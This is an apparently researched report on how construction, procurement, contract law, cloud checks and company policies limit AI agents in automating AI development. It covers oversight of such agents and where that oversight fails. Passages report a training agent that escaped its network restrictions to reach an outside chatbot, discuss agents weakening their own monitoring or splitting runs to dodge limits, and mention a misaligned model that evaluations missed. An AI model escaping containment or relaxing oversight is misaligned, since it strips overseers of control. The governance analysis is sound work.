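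Faster desk work can therefore shorten a project by only a limited amount. Suppose a campus takes 30 months, including six for site search, design and applications before crews arrive. An agent that cut those six months to one would shorten the project by five months, or about 17 percent. The saving would be larger if the agent also kept crews from waiting for parts, and close to zero if the project had to wait for a transformer anyway.

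### How voters and officials can stop a project

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centers lost 40 of these votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that banned data centers outright and four that banned those using more than 25 megawatts. The servers in a single building in Abilene use about four times that much power.

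Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, had counted 38 local ballot measures on data centers for the year by September. Nine were advisory. The other 29 would change a law or settle a question such as rezoning or a development agreement, so voters can use them to directly block a project, however much money and equipment the developer has. Citizens had put 31 of the 38 on the ballot by petition, so the votes mostly took place where opponents were already organized, and they don't show that 40 out of 41 American towns would vote the same way.

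A local ban also covers only one community, so a developer can look for land elsewhere, but state officials can stop many projects at once. Texas had attracted developers with plentiful gas and little red tape, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. But in August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott halted grid approvals for data centers until the state had audited them (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). In September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing them permits as well (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). The August order could delay about 300 large projects, though KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) found that it didn't cover many others.

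Neither kind of decision had much effect on existing capacity. Ohio still has more than 200 data centers operating, and the last buildings in Abilene appear to have started up soon after the Texas pause began. Public consent matters most before construction starts, when a developer has the least to lose by moving.

### Is construction the firmest chokepoint?

Construction is arguably the step in AI research and deployment that a purely digital agent is least able to do. It requires thousands of people working at one site for years, and approval from several independent authorities. An AI company can quickly drop its own approval rule, but it can't quickly eliminate a seven-year wait for power.

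A chokepoint is a step that the loop can't go around and that few people control. Construction meets only the first condition, because many companies can build a data center and a blocked project can move to another state. Chip manufacturing meets both conditions. If TSMC's advanced plants stopped, finished data centers all over the world would have no new chips to install.

Construction isn't slowing growth much at present, either. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, forecasts that the world's installed AI computing power will keep growing 2.3-fold a year, and finds no single compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. But it lists shortages of chips or energy, and tight regulation,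 among the most credible causes of a slowdown.

A developer can also use capacity that already exists. By Epoch AI's estimate, the world had AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, and a single frontier training run used only about 2.5 percent of installed capacity. Developers can rent much of the rest and spread one run over several sites. A company that rents only has to find a willing provider, because others have already done the physical work.

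How long this reserve would last depends on how fast training runs grow. Suppose that no new chips came into use and that runs stayed the same length. If a run now uses a share *s* of all chips, could use at most a share *m*, and grows by a factor *g* each year, the time until it reaches the limit is:

*t* = ln(*m*/*s*) / ln(*g*)

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year. If no new chips were made, a training run that starts with 2.5 percent of the world's AI chips would need all of them after 2.3 to 2.7 years at that rate. No developer could get them all, since rival companies own many of them and need them to serve customers. If a run could use at most 10 percent, growth could continue for only 10 to 12 months, or slightly less because failed chips would not be replaced.

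A halt in construction would thus cap the compute available to AI developers and end the growth of the largest training runs within a few years at most, and probably sooner. Agents could still run experiments and train more models of today's size on the chips already installed, and better algorithms could still get more out of each chip.

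## Buying, contracting and paying

A company that rents chips avoids the physical work, but it still has to commit money and make a contract. At most companies, several people handle a large purchase. An agent could do much of their desk work, but it can spend only what somebody has authorized it to.

### From request to payment

Suppose a research team wants to rent 1,000 AI chips for three months. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, this costs about $5.5 million. An order of this size typically goes through eight steps, though small companies combine some of them.

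| Step | What happens | Who usually takes responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The team describes the chips it needs, the dates and the reason | The team's leader |
| Budget check | Finance confirms that the money is available | The manager who owns the budget |
| Approval | The request goes to someone with a high enough spending limit | That manager or executive |
| Supplier vetting | The company checks the supplier's ownership, finances, security and bank details | Purchasing, security and legal staff |
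| Contract | Both sides settle the price, dates, service guarantees and penalties | An authorized signer on each side |
| Purchase order | The company sends the supplier a formal order | A buyer with purchasing authority |
| Delivery check | The team confirms that the chips are online and as fast as promised | Someone other than the buyer |
| Payment | Finance compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record, then pays | Finance staff |

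An agent could prepare nearly everything in the middle column. It could forecast how many chips the team will use, compare offers, flag unusual contract terms and match the invoice to the order. Software is especially suited to checking deliveries of compute, because it can run test calculations on every chip and record the results.

At Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory in California, only procurement staff with delegated authority may commit the lab's money. They do so by sending the purchase order, after everyone else has approved the purchase. An agent that had collected all the other approvals would still need one of these staff members to place the order.

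### Spending limits and separate roles

Companies decide who may approve a purchase mainly by its price. AI companies rarely publish their limits, but many colleges and universities do. SAIT's *Signing Authority* (2024) is a one-page schedule from a Canadian college. A purchase needs approval from the department that wants it and from the finance side. These are some of the limits:

| Side | Who approves | Limit |
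|---|---|---|
| Department | Vice president | $2 million |
| Department | President | $5 million |
| Department | President and one vice president together | $5 million and over |
| Finance | Purchasing officer | $75,000, purchase orders only |
| Finance | Purchasing manager | $1 million, purchase orders only |
| Finance | Chief financial officer or associate vice president for finance | $1 million and over |

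A $3 million purchase is above a vice president's limit, so the president and then one of the two senior finance officials must approve it. The research team's $5.5 million rental would need both the president and a vice president to sign.

Other institutions set different limits. Florida Tech's *Approval Matrix* (2020) requires a formal purchase request only above $5,000 and divides larger purchases into several price bands, the highest starting at $1 million. At SPU, another university, *Purchasing Authority Thresholds* lets the president spend anything within the operating budget approved by the trustees, but requires the trustees to approve any capital project over $250,000 in advance. A frontier AI company spends far more than any of these institutions, so its limits are probably much higher, but a purchase there can still exceed one person's authority.

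Most organizations also divide a purchase among several people. At SPU, nobody may approve their own request. Cursa's *Approvals, Budget Control, and Delegation of Authority in Purchasing*, a training course, explains that this reduces the risk of unauthorized buying, false delivery records and improper payments. An employee who could order chips, confirm their arrival and pay the invoice could pay for chips that never existed. A company that let one AI agent do all three would depend on that agent being both honest and correct. If the company split the steps among several copies of one model, the copies might well make the same mistake.

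Organizations already automate some approvals. Clemson University's *Procurement Policies and Procedures* lets departments set up automatic approval up to any reasonable limit, provided that someone has properly delegated the authority. But an employee who signs a document as the approver must use their own name, electronic signature or user ID. A department could presumably raise the limit as its software improved, though a person would still be responsible for having set it.

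### Can software make a contract?

If a company lets an AI agent send a purchase order, the resulting contract can be valid under US law even if nobody at either company has read it. The main state law is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model text that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated tool that can start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. The definition is broad enough to cover both a simple program that reorders printer paper and a modern AI agent.

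Section 14 of the act lets two programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", in the version in force in Minnesota (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Automated Transactions*). A program and a person can also form one, for instance when the person freely clicks a button that they have reason to know will complete the purchase. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

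Suppose an agent rents 64 chips for a weekend through a cloud provider's automatic booking system, for about $7,700, while everyone at both companies is asleep. The customer can't get out of the contract just because no person made a decision that night. The drafters explain in their official comments that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. They also expected that AI might one day allow programs to act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

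The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 applies a similar rule to interstate and foreign commerce, including deals in New York. A court may not reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Under section 9 of the uniform act, a supplier may prove that attribution in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. An order placed from the customer's account with the customer's credentials is strong evidence.

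An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal, and can make contracts that bind the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often follow, says that a computer program can be neither agent nor principal. The program is a tool of the person who uses it, so it is not a party to the contracts it is used to make.

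If an employee signs a contract without authority, her company may escape it by showing that the supplier had no good reason to think she had that authority. A company whose software places a bad order has a weaker excuse, since it chose the software and gave it access to the account. It could still argue that the supplier must have noticed an obvious mistake, such as an order for 10,000 chips from a customer that has never rented more than ten. US courts have decided few disputes about AI agents that exceeded their instructions, so it is less clear who would bear the loss than whether such a contract can exist.

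If an agent had no person or company behind it, its promises would bind nobody, and a supplier would have no one to sue. That would matter to a supplier counting on years of future payments, though perhaps not to one paid in full in advance.

Singapore's law is similar. Under its Electronic Transactions Act, a contract between automated systems is not invalid solely because no person reviewed it. In 2020 the country's highest court decided *Quoine v B2C2*, a case in which such systems had made a deal that no person would have accepted. A fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had left the trading program of one of its customers, B2C2, without normal market prices. The program then used a fallback price its programmer had set, 10 bitcoin for one unit of another currency, ether, which was about 250 times the market price. The exchange's software bought ether at that price on behalf of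 other customers, and Quoine canceled the trades the next day.

The court ruled that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades. A party can sometimes escape a contract made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake, but a program doesn't know anything in the legal sense. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer had known from writing the program until the trades. He had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake, so the contracts stood. One judge disagreed and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who saw the prices would have realized that something had gone badly wrong.

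This reasoning is harder to apply to a language model. B2C2's program followed fixed rules and always gave the same output for the same input, so the court could ask what its author had in mind. Nobody writes down in advance the prices a language model will accept, and thousands of people may have contributed to its training. A court might look at what the company deploying the agent knew or what instructions the company gave it, but *Quoine* doesn't settle whether it should.

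### Identity checks and chip quotas

A company can usually give an agent access to an account it already has. Opening a new account is harder because the bank or cloud provider wants to know which person or company it is dealing with.

US banks have stricter rules. A bank must verify a new customer's identity and collect their name, address, identification number and, for individuals, date of birth. For a company, it generally must also identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent and one person who controls the business. An AI agent could fill in a company's forms, but the bank would still check the company and the people who own or control it.

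When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, consulted the cloud industry, it learned that providers did not all collect the same data before opening an account. They normally required an email address and a payment method, according to BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

Large providers set a quota for each kind of machine an account can use, and new customers often start with few or none of the most powerful ones. A customer who needs more has to apply. Software may approve a small increase, but larger requests tend to go to the provider's staff, who can consider the customer's payment record, the intended use and how many chips are free in the requested region.

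Orders for thousands of chips usually go through the provider's sales team, which negotiates a reservation. Because the best chips are scarce, the provider also chooses which customers to serve. An agent could apply and answer the provider's questions, but the provider decides whether to accept the order.

### US proposals on cloud customers

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have made cloud identity checks more like those in banking, according to *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* by Slack, Duffy and colleagues. Providers would collect at least a name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account. They would verify the identity of foreign customers and of foreigners who owned at least 25 percent of a customer or had substantial control over it. Each provider could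 design its own procedure, as long as the procedure let it form a reasonable belief that customers were who they claimed to be.

US customers would give the same information, but once a provider had established that a customer and its owners were American, it would not have to verify the customer's identity. Under a separate requirement, providers would have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. That requirement rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

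A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the know-your-customer rule as a proposal. Congress has since considered narrower bills. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes one, the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. This suggests that providers still had no general duty to report.

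The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting the Bureau of Industry and Security require a license when foreign customers use controlled chips over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January and that it was waiting in a Senate committee in March. Under the bureau's older guidance, a provider that rents out computing capacity is not the exporter of what its customers create with that capacity.

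In November 2026 the bureau acted without waiting for that bill. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting compute in third countries. The rule took effect on November 19, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide a large amount of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

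The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 has a score of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centers already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. In practice, large operators now have to find out who ultimately owns each big customer.

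Bureau officials have also made customer checks a condition of some export licenses. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), approval for certain chip sales to China depends partly on the exporter requiring these checks.

None of these measures concerns whether a person or an AI agent operates the account. The 2024 proposal defines a customer as an individual or entity that contracts with the provider, and the November rule depends on where a company and its owners are based. An agent renting chips through a properly identified California company's account would satisfy both.

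### Payment systems for AI agents

Once a company has an account, it can let an agent spend from it. The simplest way is to give the agent a card number, but then the seller and the bank can't tell what the company wanted the agent to buy. Since 2025, payment and technology companies have been building systems that attach limits to the agent's permission to spend.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed digital records called mandates. If the buyer is present, they approve the final basket. If the agent will buy later on its own, the buyer signs a mandate beforehand that describes the purchase and sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released in the same month, uses a payment token that works only for one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time. Visa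 and Mastercard have their own systems, which replace the card number with a token for the agent and let the cardholder set spending rules.

A research manager could use such a system to authorize up to $500 of chip rental from one provider until Friday night. An agent that found an available server at two in the morning could then rent it immediately. The system would automatically reject a request for $600 or for a different provider. The manager still signs off, but on a type of purchase rather than each one.

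For companies, this is more practical than giving agents money of their own. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) calls it a mistake to assume that corporate agents will need any. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes how the card networks are also using business payments to develop rules for what purchasing software may do. Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard have released products for managing the risks of agents, and are working with the Singapore-based payment company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. The name is modeled on banks' know-your-customer checks.

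Many shoppers still want to make the final click themselves, according to *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026). Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, says in *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (PYMNTS, 2026) that he expects shoppers to hand over authority gradually as they use agents and gain confidence. Companies may move faster than consumers because they already delegate spending to employees and have staff who check the accounts.

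Who pays when an agent goes too far is less settled. If the purchase was within the limits, the account holder owes the money, even if it was a poor choice. If a seller charged more than a token allowed, the payment should fail, or the seller should bear the loss. The difficult cases are purchases that satisfied the technical limits but not the instructions, for example when an agent spent $450 on the wrong kind of chip. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. Mastercard is preparing for agents that overspend, but company leaders still have to decide who is accountable for them, Umoh writes in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*

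US law gives account holders limited protection against an AI agent's mistakes. It limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but a purchase may not count as unauthorized if the holder deliberately gave the agent access. For business bank transfers, the customer generally bears the loss if the bank followed, in good faith, a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on. An agent using the company's valid credentials would normally pass that procedure. A company that gives an agent access to its bank account can therefore expect to pay for the agent's mistakes, unless a contract assigns the loss to someone else.

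### A $500 rental and a $500 million contract

The price of a purchase determines how many people are involved. The table compares two purchases from the same cloud provider, again at $2.50 per chip-hour. The larger one is based on common corporate practice, not a particular deal.

| | $500 rental | $500 million contract |
|---|---|---|
| What it buys | One server with eight chips for 25 hours | About 22,800 chips for a year |
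| Budget | The team's existing budget | A major item in the company's plan, perhaps with new financing |
| Approval | A standing limit that a manager set earlier | Finance, the chief executive and usually the board |
| Supplier | Already vetted, with an open account | New checks of finances, security and capacity |
| Contract | The provider's standard online terms | Months or years of obligations that lawyers on both sides negotiate |
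| Payment | Automatic charge to a card or account | Scheduled transfers that finance staff release |

Before the $500 rental, people opened the account, accepted the terms, set the budget and gave the agent its credentials. The agent can then request a server, test it, use it and let the provider charge the account without further approval. Florida Tech's rules would not require a formal purchase request even at $5,000.

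A limit on each purchase doesn't limit total spending. An agent that made one $500 rental every hour would spend about $4.4 million in a year. A single purchase of that size would need the president's approval at SAIT. Companies can also cap daily or monthly spending and require a person to renew the agent's permission to buy. The size of the cap and the frequency of renewal then determine how much compute an agent can obtain alone.

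The $500 million contract is a hundred times SAIT's highest threshold. A head of research would have to explain why the company needs the chips, and a finance chief how it will pay for them. Security staff would examine where the company's models and data will be stored. Lawyers would negotiate what happens if the chips arrive late or the customer runs out of money. The provider also has people who check the customer's credit, reserve the chips and approve the price. It may also want proof, such as a board resolution, that the person signing has authority.

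The laws on electronic contracts don't set a maximum price, so two agents could in principle make even this deal. The customer's spending limits are company rules, and its leaders could raise them to any amount. But the deal would still involve some people. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, every member of a company's board must be a natural person. The provider may have to borrow money to buy the chips, and it and its lenders would want named executives who had agreed to the payments and a customer they could sue if the payments stopped.

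## Decisions reserved for people inside AI companies

Suppliers and lenders make sure that a named person is responsible for a large contract, but outsiders rarely check who approved a code change, a training run or a company's internal use of a new model. Each AI company largely decides for itself which of these an agent may not approve, and its published policies are the main evidence of what it has decided.

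### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Seven decisions give control over much of the development loop. The table shows who makes them, according to the companies' safety policies and security announcements. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. "Not stated" means these documents don't name an approver.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
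|---|---|---|---|
| Merging code | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Allocating compute | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Starting a large run | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve development plans, but not explicitly each run | Any of several senior leaders can veto a frontier reinforcement learning run | Not stated |
| Access to model weights | Two people | More than one person | Not stated |
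| Internal use | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A safety review, which an advisory group may check | A governance body, for some models |
| Public release | The same two; sometimes also the board and a trust | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee | A governance body, for some models |
| Shutdown | Not stated | Monitoring software in some cases; otherwise not stated | Not stated |

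Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report on the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans for development and deployment can go ahead.

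This schedule lets Anthropic give its staff a new model between reports. The next report must then explain how the company made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Both duties can apply after the model is in use.

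The policy does not require approval for merging code, although Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic merged as of November 2026. Anthropic mentions code review only in its industry-wide recommendations, as one of several likely safeguards against sabotage by AI systems. The officer must make sure the policy itself has enough resources, but nobody has a stated duty to approve how the company divides its chips.

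In an amendment to its stock market filing on November 2, Anthropic wrote that it was considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take over more research. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the company did not say which decisions.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

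OpenAI treats the move from research to internal use as a major change in risk, because the model's actions then directly affect the systems that OpenAI uses to build and run its models. During research, the model works in an isolated environment without internet access. Once employees use it in their daily work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure.

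Besides giving each senior reviewer a veto, OpenAI's rules for training runs require someone from another team to look for flaws in the safety argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer, as 卜 describes. The leader responsible for the run is also accountable for the safety argument, and this counts in performance reviews. These guidelines apply to frontier reinforcement learning, so they don't specify who approves the start of a pre-training run.

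Companies can also change who holds these powers. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied having disbanded it and told the technology site TNW that the research leaders for each risk area report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (both accounts are in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). A safety lead's veto protects against a bad decision only if the lead has enough staff and independence to find the problem.

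The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body inside the company must find the case adequate before general release. This version extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework assigns the decision to a body rather than a named post and has no general rule for approving training runs.

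### Two people for access to the weights

Under two-person access, the system lets an employee access the stored weights only after a second authorized person approves the request. A single dishonest employee or stolen account is therefore not enough to gain access.

Anthropic listed this control in May 2025 among the security measures it had introduced for its more capable models. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on those protections but says that specifics may change, so it could replace the second person with a control it considers equally strong. OpenAI described a similar rule in June 2024 that requires more than one person to approve access to storage that holds model weights.

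The rule usefully limits an agent that works through one employee's account, because the agent can't supply the second approval. It would lose most of its value if the second approver were another agent running on the same model. The rule restricts only copying the weights, so an agent can still send a model thousands of requests through an internal service and receive the answers without having access to the weights.

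Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are stricter. Once AI can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need controls that even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers can't get around. But it says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

### Who can stop a run

Stopping a model should need fewer approvals than starting one, since a training run stopped by mistake can resume from its last checkpoint. OpenAI's rules mostly follow this logic. According to 卜, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert within a set time. Unlike an ordinary approval process, where work waits until a person says yes, this one lets work continue until an alert goes unanswered.

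OpenAI has also made stopping a model faster. Its Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* page dates to November 9, 2026, tracks research workloads and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞 explains that the stop happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program.

An incident on September 20 showed that a fast switch is not enough. An agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. Monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's monitors now automatically stop the work if they detect that a model in research has reached the internet. The company also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while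 it investigated.

### Work, review and decision-making

Policies like these show what a company has reserved for people today, but not how quickly the rest is passing to agents. Pistillo and colleagues propose tracking three kinds of delegation separately:

- Work: agents write code, prepare data and supply the reward signal in training.
- Review: agents monitor other agents and check the quality of their output.
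- Decision-making: agents choose research directions or approve consequential steps.

AI companies have delegated work to agents more than they have delegated review or decision-making. By November 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from 3.1 in mid-August. Agents also do most of the review, and people look at only a tiny fraction of what agents do. Companies have delegated decision-making the least. Senior staff, such as chief executives, chief scientists and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, still make the main go or no-go decisions.

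Decision-making includes direction-setting, which means deciding which questions to study and which experiments to run, and authorization, which means approving a step whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if it were a mistake. Agents seem likely to take over direction-setting first. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and setting the overall direction was the only meaningful role left for people. An agent could take over that role one suggestion at a time, whereas somebody would normally have to change a rule before an agent could approve a release.

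Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish or report to government a list of decisions that they will not delegate, however capable their agents become. Their candidates include:

- approving a costly pre-training run or scaling up experiments
- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening the oversight of agents
- choosing which saved version of a model to develop further
- pausing development for safety reasons, or retiring a model

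The decision to weaken oversight is probably the most important of these, because an agent that could relax its own monitoring might never need permission for anything else. It is probably also the easiest to overlook. Epoch AI's task list includes deciding whether to commit a large amount of compute to a project, but not deciding whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

The proposal also asks companies to disclose any case where an agent made a reserved decision, and to show that the people who approve these decisions use their own judgment. With a list alone, a company could easily comply formally without leaving the decisions to people. For example, if the list reserved runs above a certain size, agents could launch many smaller runs that together used as much compute. The list would therefore need limits on totals as well as on individual decisions.

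It is harder to decide whether only people should control shutdowns. Pistillo and colleagues list shutting down agents and training runs among the decisions to reserve for people, presumably because an agent with that power could sabotage a rival system or a safety experiment. But OpenAI uses automatic stops because people may respond too slowly. A company could get most of the speed and most of the protection against sabotage by letting software stop a run and requiring a person to restart it.

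In October 2026, the US research organization RAND published *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues on how much oversight a research agent needs. It identifies the agent's level of autonomy as one factor. Pistillo and colleagues draw on the paper when they argue for measuring agents' access to training runs and evaluation tools as well as compute. An agent that speeds up kernels can make only narrow choices, however independently it works, but one that designs both a successor's training and its safety tests could hide a fault in either.

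The two approaches work best together. Adjusting oversight to each agent's autonomy and access suits the thousands of ordinary daily decisions that nobody could list. But someone has to judge how far to trust each agent, and that judgment may be wrong. A short, fixed list of reserved decisions still applies when the company has trusted its agents too much.

### What the law requires

California, New York and European Union laws on frontier developers mostly require companies to assess risks, publish policies and report incidents. None of these laws has a general requirement that a named person approve a training run, internal use or a release.

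California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The law lets the company choose who makes that decision. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use.

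SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so a human approval written into that framework is legally binding. But the company can leave the approval out. Anthropic and OpenAI both handle requirements such as SB 53's in documents separate from their own safety policies, so an approval rule that appears only in a voluntary safety policy may not be enforceable under SB 53. A company can also amend its legal framework if it publishes the change and gives its reasons.

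New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's approach. The bill that the legislature had passed required developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance, but this did not require those staff to approve each release.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, gives more detail on how to comply. Signatories decide whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead with development or release, and assign responsibility for those risks to senior managers. This is the closest any of the three places comes to legally requiring human approval. But these commitments concern the company's decision and its management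 structure, so a signatory could meet them without a person signing off on each training run.

The EU's AI Act sets a stricter rule for a different use of AI. When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other physical features, generally nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Legislators could write a similar rule for releasing a frontier model or giving an agent access to its weights.

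California may tighten its law, but the known proposal on automation would only require reporting. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that companies be required to report how far AI has automated their research, much as Anthropic already does voluntarily. Such reports could reveal that agents had started making decisions that people used to make, but would not prevent agents from doing so.

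Two bills in Congress would let officials intervene in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would give this power to the secretary of commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the secretary of homeland security. The official would be intervening rather than signing off, and would have to know early enough that something was wrong.

### Outside testers before release

Outside testers can find dangers that a company's own staff missed, but they usually advise on a release rather than approve it. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses most of Anthropic's board, must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but they have no veto.

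The timing further weakens the reviewers' influence, because a critical review could arrive after the decision it was meant to inform. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, but doesn't require this yet.

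Access is another problem. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot program looks much more restrictive. METR's independent assessment of research at Anthropic was also limited. Most of the decisive evidence was redacted from the published version, and a planned check of how much compute went to safety was dropped midway through the project, as Pistillo and colleagues note. Their organization, Apollo Research, has tested monitoring systems for both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has experience of such work but also an interest in getting more of it.

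Government testers could have more authority than private ones if a law gave it to them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, supports stronger public institutions that evaluate models before release. But if a company may release a model whatever the result, the test only informs the company's decision. The test would count as human sign-off only if a rule required the company to wait until an official had accepted the result.

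### Should some approvals be permanent?

The argument for fixed human approvals is that companies can't reliably tell from today's safety tests whether an agent has the goals they intended. Pistillo and colleagues cite a case in which standard evaluations failed to distinguish ordinary models from one deliberately trained to be misaligned. If such an agent could authorize training and releases, it could approve a successor with the same fault, or fund research into its own hacking skills while safety projects made no progress. These choices are harder to recognize as sabotage than a bad line of code, because a research program can disappoint for many innocent reasons.

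A fixed rule also helps when people are most tempted to drop it. If agents have been right a hundred times in a row, asking a person to approve the next decision will feel like a formality. A company that decided in advance to keep the approval doesn't have to argue for it each time.

The main argument against reserving decisions for people is that it slows research and deployment. As agents do more of the work faster, human steps account for a growing share of the remaining time. Anthropic has found that Claude spends about 80 percent of its session time waiting for human input. But that figure mostly reflects everyday questions and instructions, so it is weak evidence that reserving a handful of major decisions would cause long delays. Approving a training run that will take weeks adds little time if the reviewers are ready when the proposal arrives.

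Safety measures can take far more time and computing than the approval. OpenAI's pause in September lasted about eleven days, and safety monitoring during development requires 20 percent extra computing, according to eWeek. Reviewers are under pressure to say yes when they know that saying no will idle thousands of chips, and even more so if a competitor is about to release a similar model.

Competition can change a rule without removing the people who apply it, as happened at Anthropic. Earlier versions of its policy committed the company to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling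 Officer must still give their approval, but they can now consider competitors' behavior when deciding what risk to accept.

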